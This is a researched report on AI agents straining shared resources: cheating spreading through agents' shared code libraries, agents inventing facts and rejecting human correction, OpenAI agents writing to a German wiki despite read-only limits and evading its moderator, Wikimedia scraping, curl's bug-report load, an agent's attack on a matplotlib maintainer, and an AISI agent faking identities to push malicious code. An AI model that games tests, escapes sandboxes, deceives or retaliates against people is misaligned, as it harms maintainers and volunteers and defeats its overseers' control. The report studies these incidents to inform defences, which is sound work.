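Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

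Some agents cheated without seeing an example of cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated among agents that had an empty team record and weren't told this. Kumari describes something similar at DeepMind, where agents came to treat the automatic checks, rather than their instructions, as the real rules.

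Cheating did not always spread in Vaid's experiments. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no labels, the share of agents cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Four-fifths of the agents in the whole project ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the large total is weaker evidence about AI agents in general than it seems.

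Another randomised experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 420 teams of three agents programming tasks that could not be solved honestly. A scripted fourth agent said it had cheated, said it had reported the problem, or stayed silent. When it stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. This rose to 66.2% when it said it had cheated and fell to 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem.

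Differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Vaid's agents saw working code, often marked as approved by the system, while Ozer and colleagues' agents only read a teammate's claim and each had a different task, so they had no solution to copy. They had also been told that they had failed three times, and most cheated whatever their teammate said, which left less room for an increase. If this explanation is right, a library of accepted solutions is a more dangerous source of bad examples than a chat room.

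How often agents adopt a cheat also depends on the model. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models that had started without cheating picked up a cheat from shared memory at rates from zero to 38.7%. GPT-5.5 almost never did so, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate among the models compared here. The rates fit no simple ranking of developers. Vaid notes that a low rate may mean only that a model found the cheat difficult to carry out.

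### Notes that pass on mistakes

Shared memory can fill with falsehoods even when no agent is trying to cheat. In the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, agents built on different models share a group chat, email and documents while they pursue goals such as raising money for charity. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's account of following them as an outside observer.

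After 40 actions, a Village agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and works from the summary. These summaries tend to keep conclusions but leave out the doubts attached to them. An agent that finds a gap may fill it with something plausible but made up, which other agents then read, write down and build on.

In one incident, the agents invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them that it did not exist, they took the correction as an attempt to make them doubt reality. Their logs recorded the search, which was not evidence that the document existed. An agent later wrote a history of the Village in which the group "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A reader of that history would wrongly conclude that the humans had been mistaken.

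Another case is harder to call an honest mistake. The agents had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated refusal. The agents recorded the reply as a sign that the site was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other prospects that Heifer's teams used it to check more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%. The claim became steadily more useful to the agents, which is more typical of deception than of honest error. Repeated summaries written with a goal in mind might produce that pattern without any plan to mislead, but the claim misinformed the charities either way.

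Vaid's experiments suggest that notes pass on a willingness to cheat less readily than they pass on false facts. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This may be because the experience of seeing a cheat succeed is harder to summarize than a false fact.

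The DeepMind agents spotted the false entries, but no person was there to act on their reports. The Village agents rejected a correction from people who had spotted the false document. Prover-rho could settle the matter alone because a proof contains everything needed to test it, whereas a memory of a document can only be checked against something outside the memory. Notes would be safer if each claim included a link to its source message or file and any doubt its author had. Someone would still have to follow the link, though, and Kozobarich found that Village agents wrote exhaustive records but seldom returned to them.

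### Repairing the checker or governing the library

Paglieri and colleagues do not think a better checker would be enough, because agents looking for flaws would keep finding new ones. They draw on Ostrom's work and recommend penalties that increase with repeated offences, ways to resolve disputes, and rules the agents help to make. They also argue, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones. They therefore want open, structured channels that people monitor. The run had none of the proposed sanctions or dispute procedures, so it cannot show whether they would work.

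Their case against relying on the checker seems weakest in mathematics. The whistleblowers proposed confirming, in a separate environment, that each finished proof matched the original problem. With some extra computing, that would probably have kept out most of these false entries. The argument is stronger for an encyclopedia or a set of shared notes, where no program can verify that an entry is true.

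An earlier incident, in which OpenAI agents used a hidden message board while attacking the AI company Hugging Face, gives some support to the case for open channels. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson knew of no evidence that any of those agents had reported the attack or tried to stop it. Anderson suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The DeepMind library, by contrast, was visible to everyone, including agents inclined to object. But monitoring alone may achieve little. When Ozer and colleagues told teams that a human auditor read their chat, forbidden discussion of the tasks doubled.

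Vaid tested something close to a public penalty by adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised its author. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still cheated. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. In both cases the cheat stayed in the record for others to read. Vaid proposes that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that researchers test whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread. A library could also hold back new entries until a second agent has checked them, though this would be slower.

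Letting agents delete entries or expel one another is also risky. In a game in the AI Village, some agents secretly had to sabotage a shared program by hiding a reference to an egg in it. One agent wrongly concluded that GPT-5's badly indented code contained a coded message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also expelled an agent that had suffered a technical failure, and let the vote stand even after an administrator explained the failure. Prover-rho had better grounds for its accusation, because any other agent could have repeated its test. Requiring a repeatable test with every removal request would have protected GPT-5, and agents could easily have met that requirement in a library of proofs.

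## Wikipedia and its sister sites: automated traffic, unauthorised edits and machine-written articles

Wikipedia is a far larger shared library than the one the DeepMind agents polluted, and almost anyone can read or edit it. Volunteers write the articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit funded by donors, runs the servers for Wikipedia and for sister sites such as Wikimedia Commons (images and other media) and Wikidata (a database of facts). Bots, which are programs that visit or edit sites automatically, have put a growing load on those servers since 2024. In 2026 the Foundation also found AI agents editing without permission. Volunteers were already deleting articles that people had produced with language models.

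### What makes a bot's request expensive

The Wikimedia Foundation keeps copies of recently requested pages in regional data centres close to readers. A request for any other page goes to a core data centre, which uses far more resources. People tend to read the same pages at the same time, so the nearby copy usually serves them. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that crawlers, the bots that copy sites in bulk, also request pages hardly anyone reads, so a larger share of their requests reaches the core data centres.

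Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of this expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same visits, a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to need the core data centre. The Foundation's staff noticed this during a systems migration, when they saw that only a fraction of the expensive traffic ran JavaScript as a web browser would. A crawler that imitates a browser well enough would be counted as a person on that test, so the bots' true share of this traffic could be higher.

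The other widely quoted figure is a 50% rise in bandwidth since January 2024. Mueller and colleagues gave this figure for downloads of images, video and other media, and attributed most of the rise to programs collecting pictures from Commons for AI models. The Foundation's later statements apply it to bandwidth in general.

Human visitors notice the load from bots mainly when it coincides with another surge in traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could manage. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of the Foundation's internet connections filled up and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues say the servers should have coped with this, but bots had used up the capacity normally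 left for such surges. Petrillo and Müller point out in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that breaking news also makes the copies of pages stored near readers less useful, because every edit to an article puts its copies out of date.

The Foundation may be partly responsible for this. In a comment on Mueller and colleagues' article, HaeB, an editor on the team of Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, objected that the Foundation had long told bulk users to download its archive files instead of crawling, but had offered no such files for Commons media for over a decade. It did offer them for Wikipedia's text. The Foundation's paid service did not seem to sell a Commons media archive either, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had no approved way to get it.

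HaeB also worried about the right to fork, the freedom to copy an entire wiki and run it elsewhere, which protects volunteers if they lose confidence in the Foundation. In April 2025 the Foundation asked bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. Even if the 144 million files on Commons averaged only one megabyte each, copying them all at that speed would take about 18 months.

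Mueller replied that archive files might suit researchers and developers but not necessarily companies. Crawlers were also taking material that the Foundation already offered in bulk, because their operators want one tool that works on every site. Such a company resembles Hardin's herdsman, since it saves itself the work of writing a special program for Wikimedia while the Foundation's servers carry the extra load. The missing archive explains some of the traffic to Commons, but not the crawlers' visits to the Foundation's bug tracker and code-review pages.

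### Agents that OpenAI probably operated

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation published the results of an investigation into AI agents on its sites. It had looked particularly for agents run by OpenAI, because researchers had already found them on other public wikis. The foundation reported three kinds of activity.

Downloading was the largest activity. Agents made millions of requests to the Foundation's interfaces for programs, crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. This service answers questions that combine many facts, such as which living authors were born in a given city. The Foundation said the traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" of the service in May.

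Agents also edited wikis. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where people practise, and none appeared on pages that general readers would see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation believes was an attempt to use it as a relay for fetching data from other sites. Some agents tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool in a similar way, while others used it to keep notes on their tasks.

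The Foundation found no sign that agents had broken into its systems or data, or had used its sites to coordinate with one another. By these findings, the agents exploited the commons far more than they polluted it. The sandbox edits did not expose readers to false information, but volunteers still had to deal with them.

The Foundation said it could "confirm" some activity by OpenAI's agents, but in describing each kind of activity it wrote only that it believed OpenAI operated the agents, or that this was likely. Its post does not include the evidence linking the traffic to OpenAI. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the investigators also drew on work by outside groups, including the AI evaluation organisations METR and Transluce. Others can at least examine the edits, because the Foundation has published a list of them, which Greig (2026) links to in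 *Wikimedia Foundation*.

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the findings. It told Reuters that it appreciated them and was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity (*OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026). According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*, OpenAI has not independently verified that its agents played a part in the outage.

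### Four days in May

An outage on 7 May shows how programs that only read data can get in the way of people who write it. Wikimedia Phabricator's bug report *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) describes how aggressive scrapers (programs that extract data from a site) overloaded the database behind the query service, and many users' queries timed out. The database then began refusing requests, including those from the program that keeps it up to date, so its answers went stale. This triggered a Wikidata safeguard that slows traffic when the query service falls too far behind, and Wikidata itself started refusing requests.

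Novaknown, citing the Foundation's review of the incident, reports that at the worst point half of all outside queries timed out and six servers returned results from data more than 20 hours old.

Engineers limited the heaviest users on Friday 8 May, but the trouble lasted through the weekend. They had identified those users from a sample of one in every 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites. A scraper that sent 1,000 very demanding queries would appear in that sample only about eight times. On Monday, they searched the service's own logs, found a scraper that the sample had missed, and blocked it. Timeouts then returned to their usual level.

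The engineers did not name OpenAI in their record, and the Foundation has not said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that the sample missed, or when the agents sent their queries. If the agents had sent all their "hundreds of thousands" of queries during the outage, which lasted nearly 95 hours, they would have averaged between about 0.6 and 2.6 queries a second. That is not a high rate for a large website. Whether it could have mattered depends on how demanding each query was, because a complicated query can occupy the database for much longer than a simple one.

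The service was also already in poor condition. According to Novaknown, it runs on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes an earlier overload in which engineers at first saw no obviously abusive traffic. In April 2026, Magdinier's *Wikidata reconciliation service* reported that users of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine had been getting errors and incomplete results when they matched their records against Wikidata. In a 2024 survey, 44% of respondents did such matching. So "may have contributed" seems about right, because it is rarely possible to say which user exhausted a shared resource, and a better-maintained service might have absorbed the same traffic.

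### A message board on a disused wiki

OpenAI's agents left much clearer traces on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers unconnected to the Wikimedia Foundation. A team led by Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found about 18,000 posts by agents there. The 25-year-old site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

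The agents were doing a task that involved looking things up online. Clark writes that they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write on it, and that they found a way to write anyway. tbreak reports that they first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May 2026 and first succeeded on 24 May. In June they began to address one another, pool their answers and share ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts carried 3,700 different names over six weeks.

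For the agents, this was a working knowledge commons. Many of them contributed, and each could use what the others had found. They cooperated more than most of the simulated populations did. But they built the commons on somebody else's wiki, it helped them cheat on the task, and the site's moderator had to remove it. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the moderator started deleting pages in June and the agents made backups. One agent detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and directed others to a page whose name would come near the end.

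Weeks of deletions by the volunteer moderator did not stop the posting. Clark reports that it fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because OpenAI intervened. Whoever runs the agents can apparently end such posting within a day, but only after noticing it.

The attribution to OpenAI is firm in this case. About half the agents had names that suggested a link with the company, and about 98.5% of their edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact alone would prove the link, since anyone can choose a name and Azure has many other customers. But OpenAI then acknowledged the episode. In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company called it the "wiki incident" and said that "our agents wrote to several internet sites".

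OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks without announcing it. It said it saw the incident as similar to misbehaviour it had already described in its publications, and that no clear standard existed for reporting such things. It promised one, and by mid-September it had published a reporting framework and disclosed six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, Novaknown reports. The Foundation has not said whether it was one of them.

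Volunteers have since searched for similar traces elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported a dozen more affected websites, but much of this activity remains unconfirmed, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers who patrol recent changes on Wikipedia would probably spot stray edits quickly, but the same edits might go unnoticed for months on a small site with one owner.

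### How many new articles are machine-written

Most of the machine-written text in Wikipedia's articles seems to come from people who paste in the output of a language model, not from agents acting alone. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) estimated how common such text was among articles created in August 2024. They used two detectors, each set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles, and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy.

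A detector's errors can considerably change the estimated share of machine-written articles. If a detector flags 50 of 1,000 new articles and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones, nearly 10 of the 50 are false positives. About 40 are then machine-written, or 4% of the total, assuming the detector catches every machine-written article. If it catches only 70% of them, the true share is closer to 6%.

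So the estimate is a good rough measure of the share, but about one flagged article in five could have been flagged wrongly. Deleting everything a detector flags would treat many honest contributors as cheats and might drive some of them away. The estimate is also more than two years old, and the models and people's habits have changed a good deal since.

Wiki Education, which teaches people to edit Wikipedia, checked its participants' edits with a detector called Pangram in the second half of 2025. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports 1,406 alerts, of which 314 (22%) concerned live articles. Most of the rest came from early exercises in participants' sandboxes, such as choosing an article or drawing up a bibliography. These counts cover only one organisation's participants, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of Wikipedia's new articles are machine-written. They suggest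 that the early exercises are a good time to check, since a teacher can then talk to a student before any of the text reaches readers.

Some machine-written text is accurate and useful, and Wikipedia had plenty of bad articles before language models. But, as with code, an article now takes far less work to produce than to check.

### From speedy deletion to prohibition

English Wikipedia's volunteers normally discuss a doubtful article for about a week before an administrator deletes it. In August 2025, they began letting administrators immediately delete machine-written pages that nobody had reviewed. The rule relies on signs that anyone can see, such as references to works that do not exist or a sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user.

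This avoids the problem of unreliable detectors, because a human author would hardly leave such a sentence in an article. It also saves volunteers time on each bad page, even if people keep submitting just as many. But it catches only careless users. Someone who deletes the chatbot's greeting and checks that the references exist can still submit an article full of claims those references don't support.

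In March 2026, the volunteers went further and prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Gizmodo reports two exceptions, for light copy-editing of one's own writing and for translation. Editors can therefore challenge a passage by showing that a machine wrote it, without also having to show that it is wrong.

Wikipedia editors blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist after it had spent weeks editing. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent then complained on a blog that the editors had asked about its agency rather than the quality of its edits, though it accepted that the block was fair. Its operator, a man named Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction. He also said that he "might have suggested" the agent write about the experience, so the posts are poor evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

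The objection is reasonable. Readers benefit from an accurate, well-sourced edit whoever or whatever wrote it, and a ban on machine-written text removes good edits along with bad ones. But judging each edit on its merits takes volunteer time, which is running short. A rule about origin is crude, but it takes less time to apply once the origin is known. Such a rule makes more sense for an agent producing whole articles than for an expert who wants help with phrasing, and the copy-editing exception partly reflects this.

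It is much harder to say whether the rules work. The block on TomWikiAssist shows that editors can stop an agent they have noticed, but not how many others get through. Counting deletions wouldn't help much either, since a rise could mean more machine-written articles or more effective patrols. A better test would be to run one detector, with a known error rate, on samples of new articles from before and after March 2026, including those that volunteers have since deleted. If the flagged share fell among all submissions, the ban would probably be discouraging people from submitting machine-written articles, but if it fell only among the surviving articles, the fall would be due to the patrols.

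### Which responses resemble Ostrom's villages

Wikimedia has its own versions of the entry rules, limits, monitoring and penalties that Ostrom found in long-lasting commons, but most of them work properly only if bots and agents identify themselves truthfully.

| Response | What it does | Does it depend on bots identifying themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Bot approval | Volunteers decide which bots may edit | Yes |
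| Wikimedia Enterprise | Heavy users pay towards upkeep | Yes |
| Asking bots to slow down | Reduces load when servers fall behind | Yes, and on their cooperation |
| Rate limits by declared name | Limits what each program takes | Yes |
| Rate limits by traffic pattern | Limits what looks like one program | No, but can catch bystanders |
| Volunteer patrols | Watch for bad edits | No |
| Blocks | Penalise offenders | Only to recognise one that returns |

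Bot approval worked for years because bot operators were mostly Wikipedia editors who cared about their standing. OpenAI's agents never requested approval, and agents that aren't supposed to write on the internet at all are unlikely to do so.

Wikimedia Enterprise, launched in 2021, comes closest to having heavy users contribute. It sells companies Wikipedia's content in a more machine-readable form, with a support team and guaranteed availability, according to IBM. The Foundation also has access agreements with several technology companies, but not with OpenAI, according to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*.

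Companies pay Enterprise for convenience and reliability, since the content itself is free. A company willing to crawl the sites can take most of it without paying. The Foundation could change that by closing its sites to machines, but Petrillo and Müller explain that closing off Wikipedia would go against its mission. They propose rationing the servers instead, with several levels of access and preference for human readers and for uses that serve the mission. This fits the difference between knowledge and the facilities that hold it, because the articles can stay open to everyone even if the servers don't answer every request.

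### The disadvantage of being honest

Limits on server use tend to hit cooperative users first. Well-behaved bots check how far Wikidata's servers have fallen behind and wait if the delay is too long. A user reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*, from spring 2026, that delays were so long that such bots' requests always failed. An engineer explained that the throttling applied to bots that respect the delay signal. A scraper that ignores the signal keeps sending requests and competes with fewer bots for the servers.

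Giving a true name does not always prevent a block either. The company Geneea keeps its own copy of Wikidata, built from the Foundation's archive files and updated with the Foundation's own software. It labelled its requests with a name, a web address and a contact, as the rules require. It was blocked anyway around the start of 2026, as it complains in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked*. In January 2026, while the query service was completely down, an engineer hurriedly applied a block that also rejected someone whose program made two requests an hour.

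These are individual complaints, and nobody seems to have counted how often they occur. But they show an incentive problem. If labelled bots risk being limited and unlabelled ones may escape notice, an operator does better by leaving the label off or copying another bot's. Petrillo and Müller say that crawlers already fake their identities and that anyone can pretend to be a well-known bot.

False names also weaken penalties that rise with each offence, because whoever applies them has to recognise repeat offenders. The agents on DseWiki used 3,700 names, so a moderator who blocked each name would have seen every one as a first-time offender.

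One remedy is to encourage operators to identify themselves by offering higher limits and faster answers to any who can prove who they are. The proof would have to be something others can't copy, such as a secret key issued on registration. Anomie, another commenter on Mueller and colleagues' article, objected that such keys cannot work sensibly for open-source or web-based programs, presumably because anyone could read the key in the program's public code. This is a real problem for volunteers who write small tools, but much less of one for an AI company, which can keep a key secret.

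Even so, an agent that has bypassed its restrictions may not use the key. Its developer would have to attach the identification to all traffic leaving its systems, whatever the agent does, or publish the network addresses its agents use. The Wikimedia Foundation asks for something similar as a minimum. It wants nonprofit site owners to be able to identify AI companies' systems easily and choose how those systems interact with their services. Such identification would not have kept the agents off DseWiki, but the moderator could have seen within minutes whom to contact.

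## Open-source projects facing machine-written reports and fake identities

Open-source maintainers can't safely ignore messages from strangers, because any message may describe a real flaw, whereas the moderator of a disused wiki can delete an agent's posts without studying them. AI tools have made bug reports and proposed changes much easier to produce, and the data-transfer tool curl received so many that its maintainers refused all security reports for a month. In other cases, an AI agent published an attack on a maintainer who had refused its code, and another agent invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code.

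### Why maintainers' attention runs out

Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and estimates that it now has perhaps thirty billion installations. Each additional security report takes up his time, though an additional installation does not. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the work: checking the claim, judging how serious it is, writing a fix, tracing when the flaw entered the code, and writing a public advisory, while corresponding with the reporter and the rest of the security team.

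Open-source code is a public good, but its maintainers' attention is a common-pool resource. Access to that attention is hard to restrict, because a project that turns reporters away may miss a serious flaw. Stenberg points out that an almost unlimited number of people can look for problems, while a few overloaded maintainers deal with what they find.

Maintainers also have to spend time defending their decisions to reject claims. In December 2025, curl's team fixed a bug but decided it was too unlikely to harm anyone to be listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked the team for its reasons in February, May and June 2026, got much the same answer each time, and finally agreed with the team.

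### Paying for reports

In April 2019, curl began paying rewards for vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne, a platform for such reports. By Stenberg's count, it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of submissions that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg blames made-up reports written by AI, but also weaker reports from people, some of whom had presumably been misled by AI tools they didn't mention. Other reporters argued at length that their findings were critical but did nothing to help fix them.

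Such a scheme attracts bad reports once they are easy to write, because even a report that will probably fail has a worthwhile expected reward. The average reward was about $1,150, so a report with a 15% chance of success was worth about $170 to its sender, and one with a 5% chance about $57. That is poor pay for a day spent reading code but good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot. Even at a 1% chance, the sender can expect about $11, and the maintainers still have to read the report.

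Curl stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. It also moved its bug reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code, and repeated its threat to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who sent in slop. Joshua Rogers, well known for finding bugs with AI tools, thought ending the bounties was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

Money can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne found that report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly at other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Stenberg suspects the rewards played a big part but says he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others. The chance to claim a flaw in software that nearly everyone uses may also have attracted people.

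Later events don't settle the question either. The number of reports fell substantially in February, but curl had ended the rewards and changed platforms at the same time. The maintainers found GitHub's reporting system unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. They then received more reports than before, and the reports were much better.

### Better reports, more work

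In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that "The slop situation is not a problem anymore". When a reader asked what curl had done to achieve this, Stenberg replied that the tools had changed and curl had not. That seems the most likely explanation, though the loss of rewards may also have discouraged the people who sent the worst reports.

The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15–16%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. But by late May 2026, reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, more than one a day. Fewer than 5 of every 100 reports in 2025 were vulnerabilities. At the 2026 rate, the same period would bring 200 reports, about 30 of them vulnerabilities, so the number that were not would rise from more than 95 to about 170.

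The number of reports that don't describe a vulnerability probably rose by more than three-quarters, even as the quality of reports improved. Many of these now point to ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, so they are more useful than made-up ones. Reports of real vulnerabilities rose about sixfold, and these take the most work because maintainers must fix each vulnerability and publish an advisory as well as read the report.

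Four counts from 2026 show how AI-assisted findings fared once curl's team had examined them.

| Source of the findings | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received in one week of April | 7 | 1 |
| Flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model called confirmed, May | 5 | 1 |
| A week's search by the security firm Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
| A scan with OSS-Scanner | 45 | 5 |

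The April and June figures come from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 11 April 2026 and his email of 12 June. Some findings not counted in the last column were still real bugs. In the last scan, described in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, there were another 36 of these, so only four findings were wrong. The Mythos report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms.

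There is good evidence that AI tools have helped curl. Stenberg credits three of them with prompting between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. AISLE, which makes one of the tools, attributes 24 code changes and the discovery of five published vulnerabilities to its own work before the rewards ended. AISLE is advertising its product, but its count is consistent with Stenberg's larger total. Curl's maintainers also use AI to review proposed changes, alongside human review, and Stenberg says the code would be worse without the AI reviews. He advises every project to scan its code with AI tools, because attackers will do the same.

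The most serious find came on 15 September 2026, when Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanner to report a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. Stenberg called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time and praised the report highly. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A team with a month-long backlog might have left the report unread while it worked through bugs that no user had ever encountered.

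Most of the reports are far less important. Curl's June release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, but none was above medium severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Stenberg complains that AI tools keep finding strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. When he wrote about the OSS-Scanner bugs, the maintainers had not dealt with eleven of them, and he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

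By late May, Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about it. He wrote that he could ignore the reports but felt responsible for software he had helped put on so many devices. Many of curl's reporters submit accurate and useful reports, but together they can still exhaust the people who have to handle them.

### The refused patch

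Projects also have to review proposed changes to their code. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had responded to a surge of poor AI-assisted code by requiring every new change to involve a human who could show that they understood it.

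In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the pull request under this rule. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, based partly on invented details. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

The agent's main complaint was that Shambaugh had judged the author and not the code, the same objection that a blocked agent made on Wikipedia. In this case, the author also mattered because the task was labelled "Good first issue", which marks work set aside for beginners (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had found the improvement, measured it and written it up himself, which took longer than making the change would have. He wanted a newcomer to learn from it and perhaps stay with the project. Only one contributor can complete such a task,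 so an agent that does it takes away a beginner's chance to learn from it, even if the agent's code is perfect.

The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone. A commenter on Shambaugh's post objected that a human beginner would then have wasted their time too, and that rejecting the code on technical grounds would have avoided the dispute. The first point is fair, although a beginner would at least have learned something from the review. In making the second, the commenter overlooks the purpose of the rule, which is to spare maintainers a technical review of every machine-written submission.

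How much the agent did by itself remains uncertain. Its anonymous operator claimed to have given it little guidance beyond replies of five to ten words. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. The operator also shared a file of personality instructions, which told the agent to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The agent's 59 hours of continuous activity support the first explanation, but no outsider has seen its full logs.

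The episode matters to other maintainers because it made refusing a request more of a burden. Closing the request was routine, but dealing with the attack took Shambaugh days. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its post instead of reading his account or the original discussion. The news site Ars Technica then published quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them. In the evolutionary models, investigators lose a fixed amount for each check and never face retaliation. A volunteer who expects a refusal to lead to several days of this may accept doubtful code or stop reviewing.

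### Invented people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a computer-security challenge and left them connected to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code, which the maintainer refused to do. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

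The actions were unevenly spread across the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one Mythos 5 run in five therefore went beyond its task, but this is little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In others, agents went beyond the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. The agents had not been instructed either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so.

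The agent behaved as a deceiver in the sense used for the simulations, since its fake identities worked only if the maintainer took them for real people. The technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves unclear whether the agent knew that the maintainer was real. AISI says its evidence on whether the agent took the whole situation for fiction is mixed, though the effect on the maintainer was the same either way. So far, the account rests on AISI's own investigation. AISI declined to be interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but it plans an independent review by METR.

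The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. Until then, only outsiders were in a position to notice it. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public grew suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. A maintainer with twenty other requests to review would presumably find it harder to be vigilant.

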